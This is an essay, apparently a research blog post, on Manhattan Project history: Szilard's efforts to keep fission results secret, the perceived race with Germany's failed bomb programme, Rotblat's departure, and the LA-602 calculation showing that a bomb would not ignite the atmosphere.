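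Joliot insisted that he had no other reasons, but his colleagues recalled several more when historians asked them. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The team also needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than any bomb. And they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia were promoting it. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible to them. Fermi had written to them, but he hadn't mentioned the plan.

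After some days Pegram decided that Columbia should publish as well. According to Szilard, the decision rested on a false premise. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact Szilard had told Goldhaber the results, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. Because the secrecy scheme was informal and had no agreed list of members, it was hard to tell whether someone who knew the results was part of the scheme or had learned of them through a leak.

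### The paper of 22 April

The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. The French paper followed a week later and put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four. That was too high, and it made a chain reaction look easier than it is. The paper convinced many physicists who had been unsure.

In Britain, the paper led Thomson to approach the government. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the Reich education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office about an explosive of unheard-of power. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and a secret project in the War Office followed immediately. The paper may also have prompted letters to the Soviet Academy of Sciences from Igor Kurchatov, later the head of the Soviet bomb project, and others, though Weart is less sure of this.

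He describes Szilard's effort as having come within an inch of success and then failed disastrously, but both claims seem too strong. The scheme could probably have achieved a delay of some months at most. French consent would have kept the neutron count out of print for a while, and few laboratories had the equipment to repeat it. But three groups had found the neutrons within weeks of one another, and German physicists had already read that they existed.

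Szilard took the defeat calmly. In July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that when they did, physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense". He was right about the questions, as nobody had yet published on which moderator would work, how to arrange the uranium in it, or what else a reactor might produce.

### The second attempt

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the neutral United States continued, so Szilard now mainly had to persuade Americans to stop.

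Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and he asked Tate not to print it until further notice. He also used the paper as a threat. He recalled proposing to Einstein that they say he would publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Einstein passed the message to Sachs, who forwarded it to Roosevelt, and another meeting of the uranium committee followed. Szilard seems unlikely to have carried out the threat.

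At that meeting, on 27 April, Szilard asked again for help with secrecy. Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary, without any action by the government. At about the same time, Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

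The next result was more important. Using graphite bought with the Army's $6,000, Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, as a moderator must to be useful. Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had chosen publication the year before, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to withhold the measurement, and Fermi agreed.

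In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. In it he described how a reactor would make what is now called plutonium, and predicted that the new element would undergo fission. Turner was thinking about energy and did not realise that he had found a route to a bomb. He considered the idea too speculative to do harm, but wanted someone else to judge. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of the idea. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not exist, and Turner had publication of his delayed.

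Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made neptunium, the first new element in Turner's series. They had not connected their work on new elements with fission, so they were not defying anyone by publishing it. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The letter showed that self-censorship depends on authors recognising which of their results are dangerous.

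By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a way to keep sensitive fission papers out of the journals. He had recently joined the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and had argued for censorship at a meeting. The council set up a committee on publications and made him chairman of its uranium subcommittee. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His reviewers would clear the harmless papers for publication and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected the sensitive papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

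This was Szilard's design with one large change: a committee now decided what was dangerous. Some editors and scientists had reservations, but they agreed. As France was collapsing, Lawrence wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but now felt they were "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, a year and a half before the country entered the war.

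Weart credits the war for Breit's success, and that must be most of the explanation, but Breit also had an easier job. He needed the cooperation of journal editors in one country, not the consent of laboratories in four, and he could write to them as an officer of a national body. Wellerstein, in his interview with Grace, called the 1939 campaign a modest success, but he considers it Szilard's most important contribution to the story because it led to the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. The people who built that system thought it would be temporary. Civilian officials took it over from the physicists, and by 1943 the Army had taken it over from them.

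### Did secrecy buy time?

For secrecy to gain time against a rival, four things have to be true, or nearly true:

1. Every laboratory that can produce the dangerous results joins.
2. Rivals do not find the results for themselves.
3. The silence gives nothing away.
4. The delay hurts the rivals more than it hurts the people keeping the secret.

Szilard's plan needed every research group to take part, and in 1939 it failed because the Paris group would not. In 1940 secrecy held within the United States, except for McMillan and Abelson's letter from Berkeley, but not in other countries. Ord reports that Soviet scientists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite is and published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940. German scientists published their own discovery of neptunium in 1942. These publications seem to have done little damage. The countries that had most to gain from the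 Soviet and German papers apparently did not notice them at the time, and the Soviets found the Berkeley letter three years late, after their spies had told them what to look for. A published result helps a rival only if someone there recognizes its importance, and McMillan and Abelson had not recognized the importance of their own.

Whether rivals rediscovered the secrets varied from one to the next. The dates below come from Ord, except those for Germany and graphite.

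| Result kept secret in the United States | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium works best as separate lumps in a lattice (Szilard, July 1939) | First tried in February 1945 | Found in 1943, after spies reported that reactors could run on natural uranium |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons (Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940) | Contrary measurement in January 1941 | Measured and published in 1940 |
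| A reactor makes a new fissionable element (Turner, May 1940) | Worked out in July 1940 | Learned from spies in 1943 |

Turner's idea stayed secret from Germany for about two months. The Berkeley letter came out during that time and could have given the Germans a hint, although Ord thinks it went unnoticed. The British had the same idea in early 1941. American secrecy hardly hindered the German search for plutonium. The Germans went on to isolate neptunium, but they failed to find plutonium because they lacked a strong enough source of neutrons.

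The lattice is better evidence that Szilard's secrecy mattered, though it gets less attention. German scientists mostly tried layers of uranium and moderator, which Ord thinks undoubtedly slowed them down. Soviet scientists considered only uniform mixtures, which made a natural-uranium reactor look impossible. Szilard's withheld paper could have corrected both mistakes. But the Soviets found the lattice almost immediately once they knew that natural uranium would work, so the hard part may have been knowing that a solution existed.

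### The graphite question

The best-known claim for secrecy concerns graphite. Weart wrote in 1976 that if Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in carbon had been published, it might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured the absorption in graphite and got a discouragingly high figure. The Germans then gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. On this view, they would have looked for Bothe's mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure.

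Historians have since rejected much of this story. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, blamed Bothe in 1967. Mark Walker, an American historian who studied some 400 declassified German reports, discredited Heisenberg's account. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), by Patrick Park of Princeton University and colleagues, compares the American and German experiments. It shows that both sides used a wrong value for how readily carbon scatters neutrons, which made all the wartime absorption figures unreliable, including Fermi's. Bothe's graphite also contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi tested, and was in fact useless as a moderator.

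The Americans nearly ruled out graphite themselves. According to EPJ's summary of the same research, *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, Fermi's test results in January 1941 were just as discouraging as Bothe's that month. Graphite became practical in the United States because an exceptionally low-boron petroleum coke from Pennsylvania was discovered later that year.

If this is right, Germany's main problem was a lack of pure graphite, not the lack of Fermi's figure for how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The figure might still have helped, because a physicist who believed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons would have blamed impurities and looked for purer graphite. But the Soviet result was in print and apparently prompted nobody in Germany to look. The evidence supports little more than Weart's "conceivably".

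### What silence gave away and what it cost

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes fissions without being struck by a neutron, inferred the secret from the lack of publications. He looked through foreign journals and found that the leading American names no longer appeared. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say so. Ord tells the story without naming Flerov and dates the inference to 1940. The usual date of early 1942 fits better, since Breit's censorship began only in June 1940 and a few months without papers would have been weak evidence. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this. Regularly publishing harmless papers under the same names might have hidden the gap, but the people who could have written them were busy.

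It is unclear whether anyone in Germany drew the same conclusion. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein reported finding almost nothing published on what the Axis powers knew. He warned that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence of ignorance, because German intelligence may have had reports that nobody believed or passed on.

Secrecy also hindered the side that practised it. The French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them. The American figure for carbon was secret from the British too, so they thought carbon an unlikely choice, and the Americans corrected them only later. In the United States, Briggs told Sachs in spring 1940 that Szilard and Fermi, who had produced the figures, should not attend the next meeting of the uranium committee because these matters were secret. Sachs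 objected angrily, and in the end both men went.

Katja Grace reached cautious conclusions about Szilard's secrecy efforts in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from AI. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, lists her conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them. Grace found that Szilard's patent did not usefully keep the idea secret or interest the military, but that his later efforts caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results and seem to have encouraged further secrecy. She also concluded that the effort largely ended when Joliot refused. That is true of the 1939 campaign, but the graphite figure, Turner's paper and Breit's committee all came in 1940.

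She judged that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She added that this may not have made much difference, since the German programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The lattice gives some support to the first judgement, and the graphite figure gives a little. The second judgement depends on how close Germany ever came to a bomb, which Szilard and his friends could not have known in 1940.

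## The race with Germany as a reason to build

Szilard wanted to keep fission results from Germany, and he wanted the American government to work on the bomb, both because he was afraid that Hitler would get it first. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports of it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, described the reasoning in a 1985 article quoted in the blog post *Leaving Manhatten Project* (2005). He had convinced himself that the Allies could only stop Germany from using a bomb by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He never expected them to drop it, even on Germany. His argument assumes that Germany could make a bomb during the war and that only this threat would stop Germany from using it. If so, the Allies had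 to have theirs first, or at least not much later.

### What the Allies had to go on

In 1941 and 1942 there were good reasons to think Germany could make a bomb, though hardly any of them rested on information from inside Germany. German chemists had discovered fission, and Heisenberg and his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker were leaders in their field. The German and American governments had both taken up uranium in 1939, within months of each other, but many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum.

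Arthur Compton, who ran the Met Lab, wrote to Bush on 22 June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. He had no intelligence reports to support this. He assumed that German physicists were as able as American ones and had started earlier. The assumption was cautious and reasonable, but it also suited Compton, who wanted his own laboratory's work to go faster.

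Later the Allies learned that Germany was collecting heavy water. Nobody could think of a use for it except in a chain reaction, according to The New York Review of Books. After Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, the Germans quickly rebuilt it, HistoryNet reports.

The claim about deterrence got much less scrutiny. A threat only deters an enemy who knows about it, and the Allies kept their project secret. Rotblat himself came to think that even a known threat would not have deterred Hitler. The Allies could also keep Germany from using a bomb by stopping it from making one. *An Early History of Heavy Water* recounts how, on 20 February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the last Norwegian shipment of heavy water to Germany. Such sabotage took few resources, but it worked only because the German reactor depended on one scarce material from one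 plant.

### What Germany was doing

The German effort began in April 1939 as two rival projects. Abraham Esau, who headed the physics section of the Reich Research Council, held a conference in Berlin that recommended securing the country's uranium and banning its export. Meanwhile, the Army's ordnance department gave the subject to Kurt Diebner, its expert on nuclear physics and explosives. Within days of the outbreak of war, the Army ordered Esau's group to stop and took its uranium oxide (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). The Army also drafted Heisenberg to work out the theory and took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin.

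By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, with either separated uranium-235 or plutonium, but would take many years. On 5 December 1941, with the German advance stalling outside Moscow, the Army's research chief, Erich Schumann, told the institutes that the work was justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". Eleven days later the Army decided to sharply cut the project's funding and hand it back to the Research Council.

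The second decision came in early June 1942, when Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the munitions minister. (Reed dates the meeting to 6 June; *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) dates it to 4 June.) Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, and Heisenberg reportedly answered about the size of a pineapple. But he said that Germany could not make one, because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor.

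At almost the same moments the United States was deciding the opposite.

| Date | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1939 | Army takes over uranium research | Roosevelt sets up the uranium committee |
| December 1941 – January 1942 | Army decides to cut funding and give up control | Roosevelt approves Bush's report |
| June 1942 | Speer approves a reactor bunker | Army engineers begin taking over the project |
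| Spring 1944 | Berlin pile holds 1.5 tons of heavy water | Chicago's heavy-water reactor starts up with more than 6 tons |
| March – April 1945 | Last pile fails to reach a chain reaction | Three Hanford reactors run together at full power |

The German reactor work was respectable at first. In May 1942 Heisenberg and Robert Döpel put three-quarters of a ton of uranium powder and 140 kilograms of heavy water into an aluminium sphere in Leipzig, with a neutron source at the centre. More neutrons came out of the sphere than the source supplied. They calculated that ten tons of solid uranium and about five tons of heavy water should sustain a chain reaction. In March, Fermi's best lattice was still producing only about 92 neutrons for every 100 in the previous generation, though the two results are not directly comparable. On 23 June, the day after Compton wrote his memo, hydrogen escaping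 from the Leipzig pile exploded and destroyed it.

Germany never obtained the five tons. Its last pile, in a rock-cut wine cellar at Haigerloch in the south, had 664 uranium cubes hanging on wires in a ton and a half of heavy water. The physicists estimated that it would have to be one and a half times as large to work. In 2009 Italian engineers modelled it with modern software and found that each generation of neutrons would have been about 85 per cent as large as the one before. The cubes were too close together, because neutrons need to cross about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down properly and the gaps were only five to eight centimetres.

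### Why there was no German bomb

The three usual explanations for Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb are that it lacked the resources, that its scientists made mistakes, or that they did not want to succeed. Reed (2025), reviewing Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes.

Limited resources best explain Germany's decisions of 1941 and 1942, because the people who made those decisions talked about resources. The Army wanted results in time for the war, and Heisenberg told Speer's meeting that Germany had no way to get the material. Gottstein concludes that the government gave up on the bomb because it would be very expensive, slow and useless for winning the war. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg for twenty years and is on his side, but he and Reed largely agree on this point. Heisenberg was very likely right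 that Germany could not build a bomb during the war, but wrong to think that its enemies probably couldn't either. The Americans built their huge plants safe from bombing, while the German physicists spent much of 1943 to 1945 moving their laboratories away from air raids.

Scientific mistakes explain why the German reactor took so long. Apart from the trouble with graphite, the best documented mistake was in how the uranium was arranged. Ord's date of February 1945 for the first German lattice is right only for Heisenberg's group. Diebner, working separately at Gottow outside Berlin, thought of separating the uranium into pieces in the first half of 1942, and his piles of uranium cubes soon gave better results than anyone else's. Heisenberg kept to layers of plates until the last pile. American secrecy about the lattice therefore kept the idea from Diebner for less than three years, and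 after that Heisenberg's group could have followed Diebner's results but didn't. Heisenberg also believed that a working reactor would settle by itself at about 800 °C, so the German piles had no proper controls, and one might have melted if it had worked.

Germany's decision against a bomb is harder to blame on a mistake about critical mass. An anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in spring 1942 put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kilograms, a range that includes the true value. Someone had therefore probably thought of a fast-neutron bomb, although Ord thinks the Germans probably never considered one. The American Academy's estimate from a few months earlier was nearly the same, yet the two governments made opposite decisions.

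Heisenberg later gave a far larger number, which confuses matters. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. When the news of Hiroshima came, Heisenberg said he could not believe the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. Hahn asked why he used to say 50 kilograms, and Heisenberg answered evasively. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, took the two tons as a sign that Heisenberg had never worked on a weapon. Gottstein thinks he had simply forgotten. Eight days later Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with a correct theory of the bomb, which suggests that he could have worked it out earlier if he had tried.

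The idea that the Germans held back on purpose has the weakest support. At Farm Hall, Weizsäcker said that they had not really wanted to make the bomb, and that with the Americans' devotion they could have succeeded. Hahn replied, "I do not believe that." In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk turned Weizsäcker's claim into a story that Heisenberg had secretly denied Hitler the weapon. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he did not want to be taken for someone who had resisted. According to Gottstein, Heisenberg was relieved not to have to choose. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* says he took up the uranium work with his usual zeal and had to be in charge of it. In the recordings quoted in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project*, his first guess about Hiroshima was that some American "dilettante" had bluffed his own government. If Heisenberg had deliberately held back from a feasible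 weapon, he is unlikely to have been so sure that nobody else could make it.

Reluctance among German scientists may still have mattered a little. The American programme changed course after Oliphant and Lawrence pestered people in Washington, and nobody in Germany seems to have campaigned in the same way. Even slight reluctance could have been enough to prevent such a campaign, and it would have left little evidence.

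### A conversation in Copenhagen

In September 1941 Heisenberg visited Bohr in German-occupied Denmark. Gottstein, who heard the story from Heisenberg in 1969, says Heisenberg wanted to ask whether the world's physicists might agree not to build atomic bombs. If so, he put it much too cautiously, because talking about the project could have cost him his life. He also told Bohr that Germany was going to win the war. Bohr broke off the conversation when the subject of bombs came up, and afterwards believed that Germany was building one under Heisenberg's leadership.

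The accounts of this meeting all date from long afterwards. Bohr's is in letters that he drafted from the late 1950s and never sent. He did not remember any proposal for an agreement, and by Gottstein's account Heisenberg never got as far as making one. Even if he had, it is difficult to see why Bohr should have trusted a proposal from a man who had a German travel permit and expected a German victory. The visit therefore increased the fear of a German bomb, three months before the German Army lost interest in it. A year later Hans Jensen, a physicist on the German reactor project, visited Bohr and told him that Germany was not working on a bomb. Bohr and his colleagues thought Jensen was honest but doubted that he knew everything the Germans were doing.

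### How the Allies found out

The American project got its own intelligence group only in late 1943, more than a year after Groves took command. Britain had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist at a scientific publisher in Germany. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. They could follow Heisenberg's movements fairly easily, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Bohr, who had escaped to Britain that autumn, recalled in one of his drafts that the intelligence reports had already ruled out the possibility that Germany could build a bomb before the war ended.

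Groves did not accept this as final. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, that he agreed a German atomic attack was unlikely. But there were repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest, and he wanted these explained away before he could disregard the danger. In February Stimson told selected members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he told some of the same men that it had been in one.

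To settle the question, Groves had helped set up a mission of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies. It went first to Italy and found no work on atomic explosives there. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists personally, then joined as chief scientist for France and Germany. In Paris in August 1944, Joliot-Curie gave the mission the names of the leading Germans, and a university catalogue showed that Weizsäcker had a post at Strasbourg.

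The Allies took Strasbourg in late November. In Weizsäcker's office the Alsos team found letters and files that identified the head of the uranium project and gave the addresses and telephone numbers of its main institutes. From this and other evidence Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He was not entirely sure until he had checked further, and Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the mission had the German scientists and their uranium. At Haigerloch the mission found the uranium buried in a field and the heavy water in petrol cans in a country mill.

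### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Rotblat had doubts before Strasbourg. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 article, he recalls his shock at a dinner in March 1944 when Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. He had also seen how long the work was taking the Americans, even with all their resources, and reasoned that Germany was unlikely to be quicker. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, which was much the same reason Groves gave Dill.

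When Joseph Rotblat learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project and return to Britain. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could disprove it because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The chief of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

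Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave the bomb project as he had. The reason he heard most often was that they were curious whether the calculations were right and thought the argument about the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought all these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how their work would be used. He based this on conversations, some of them many years later, so his picture of the majority may be unfair. But he did not claim to be better than they were, and after forty years he could not guarantee that he would act differently in the same situation.

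### Was there a race?

Haydn Belfield, who studies risks to the survival of humanity, argued in 2022 that the race with Germany was an illusion. Germany decided against a large project in 1942, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one during the war. Ord's figures mostly support this: Japan had about 100 researchers on the problem, and the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Belfield argues that the scientists' advocacy mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade, because the United States would not have spent so much without it. He compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By 1961 it had four, while the United States had about forty. He advises making sure that a rival is racing before starting to race,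 and being wary when people insist on secrecy. He also advises experts not to give up their influence too easily.

Walker's judgement about the American investment supports the middle of this argument. The figure of a decade is a guess, as Belfield more or less admits. I disagree more with the word "illusion", at least for the beginning.

Roosevelt approved Bush's report in January 1942, a month after the German Army decided to cut its support for the German project and five months before the meeting with Speer. Both countries then had research projects of roughly similar standing, and neither knew what the other had decided.

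Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. Under such uncertainty, building makes sense, roughly, if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of a German bomb during the war, *L* is the harm if only Germany had one, *r* is the share of that harm an Allied bomb would prevent, and *C* is everything lost by building, including whatever dangers the new weapon brings. Hitler was winning the war in Europe, so *L* was enormous, and even a *p* of ten per cent could justify spending a great deal of money. The argument is weakest on *r*, which depends on whether Hitler could be deterred, and on the dangers in *C*, which few people were considering in 1941.

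The same inequality gives a different answer later, because *p* kept falling. British intelligence lowered it in 1943, and so did the American project itself, since anyone who had seen the size of Oak Ridge could judge how unlikely it was that Germany had built the equivalent under Allied bombing without anyone noticing. But by 1944 the United States had spent most of the money, so stopping would have saved fairly little. A small remaining chance of a German bomb could therefore still seem reason enough to finish, unless one gave great weight to the dangers of the bomb itself.

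In 1942 Compton treated the lack of information about Germany as a reason to hurry, and in 1944 Groves treated the lack of any sign of a German bomb as insufficient reason to relax. Each position is defensible when the danger is a Nazi bomb, but together they meant that hardly any evidence short of Germany's defeat could end the project. Groves ran both the bomb project and much of the intelligence work on the German program, and the scientists who might have questioned the need to continue knew only part of what he knew. Germany's surrender on 7 May 1945 removed the last doubt about a German bomb, but work continued for the ten weeks to the Trinity test, with Japan as the target.

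## The calculation that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942, about a month after Heisenberg told Speer that Germany could not make a bomb, a small group of theorists in California realized that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, whichever country built it first. The explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on earth. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy they released might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. If this reaction kept spreading, a single bomb test would burn the air of the whole planet.

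As Ord points out, a German bomb would have carried the same risk, so the United States could not have removed it by giving up its own project. But American physicists could find out whether the danger was real, and they turned out to have three years to do so before there was a bomb to test.

### Teller's question

*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight physicists who met at Berkeley that July, among them Bethe, Teller and Emil Konopinski. Besides the fission bomb, they discussed a weapon that Fermi had suggested to Teller in 1941, in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. Konopinski proposed adding tritium, a still heavier form.

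The worry about the air grew out of the idea that a bomb could ignite deuterium. In a 1991 interview, printed in the science journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what would happen to the air around an atomic explosion. Two nitrogen nuclei could collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy, so a bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air as well.

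Oppenheimer thought this a terrible possibility and took a train east to tell Compton, his superior. Compton met him at the station and drove him to a holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. By his account, the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm the air was safe.

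Meanwhile Bethe did the calculation. He was unusually well prepared, having worked out a few years earlier how nuclear reactions power the stars. Each nitrogen nucleus carries seven positive charges, so two nuclei repel each other strongly, and they can fuse only if they come close enough to touch. Pushing them together takes about 8.5 million electronvolts (MeV), a threshold called the Coulomb barrier. Nuclei with less energy occasionally tunnel through it, but the chance drops steeply as the energy falls. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. At that temperature, by Wiescher and Langanke's figures, even the nuclei with the best chance of fusing have only a few hundred thousand electronvolts.

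Bethe made the first check in about the time Oppenheimer was away in Michigan, and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He remembered that this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer when he got back.

### What the physicists had before Trinity

Teller pursued the problem further at Los Alamos by giving it to Konopinski, whom Bethe described as a very good calculator. Bethe remembered one or two very good papers that settled the question in detail. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, but the report does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check what they proved.

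Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the calculation that is now public, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), and dated it 14 August 1946. That was thirteen months after the Trinity test, although press accounts often cite the report as the work that cleared the test. It probably follows much the same reasoning as the wartime work, but some of its steps may not have been available in July 1945.

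In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". He was trying to persuade Fermi that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier. Still, he had followed the problem more closely than almost anyone. The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted did not take place before Trinity, and nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

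People's feelings on the night of the test depended a good deal on whether they had done the calculation. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the air. He worried only about the initiator, a small device that starts the chain reaction, because he had helped design it. Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. But when James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, saw a much bigger and longer flash than he expected, he first thought that the ignition people had been joking about a few minutes earlier had happened.

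### How LA-602 works

LA-602 compares how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation. If the loss is greater at every temperature, a heated region cools and the reaction dies out. Where the three physicists lacked data, they chose the assumption more favorable to ignition.

To calculate the energy gain, they assumed that each fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 MeV, the energy set free when the nuclei rearrange into magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Since nobody had measured the fusion cross-section, they used the size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which assumes that any two nuclei that touch will fuse. They kept this figure in one version of the calculation even for nuclei too slow to cross the Coulomb barrier, and in the other reduced it at low energies according to the probability of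 tunnelling.

A cubic centimetre of air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres a second on average. Multiplying density, cross-section and speed gives a rate of 150,000 fusions per second for each nucleus, so a nucleus would fuse about once every seven microseconds. Each fusion uses up two nuclei, so half of the 17.7 MeV released counts towards each, and the air gains about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

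The energy losses come mainly from electrons. The fast fragments from a fusion reaction share their energy quickly with other nuclei and more slowly with electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, and air at these temperatures is so transparent that the X-rays escape. LA-602 argues that even in a region of hot air big enough to trap the X-rays, the radiation would absorb so much heat that the fusion energy would be many orders of magnitude too small to keep it at the necessary temperature.

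The safety factor is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. Ignition requires it to fall below one. It decreases as the temperature rises and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV.

That looks like a narrow margin for the survival of the planet, even though it already includes the exaggerated cross-section. But the air has to reach 10 MeV first, and a small hot spot will not do. The fragments must stop inside the hot region, or they carry their energy away into cold air. The report therefore considers a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius and works out what it would take to heat it:

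| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nuclei in the sphere | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Electrons in the sphere | 3 × 10³² |
| Energy to heat them (nuclei at 10 MeV, electrons cooler) | a little under 10³³ MeV |
| Energy from complete fission of one kilogram | about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV |
| Fissile material needed | about 1.5 million kilograms |
| Material that fissioned at Trinity | roughly 1 kilogram |

Several of these exponents are hard to read in the surviving scan of the report, but arithmetic confirms them. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and holds about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the nuclei alone have an average energy of 15 MeV each, or 6 × 10³² MeV in all. Supplying that energy would take 1.2 million kilograms of fissile material. The electrons account for the rest.

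A million and a half kilograms of uranium would explode with the force of about 30,000 megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever detonated, a Soviet one in 1961, yielded 50 megatons. The 1.5 million kilograms is also an underestimate, because it assumes that every nucleus splits and that all the energy heats the sphere, whereas a fission bomb gives off most of its energy as radiation. But the report warns that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous in this respect, since deuterium radiates less.

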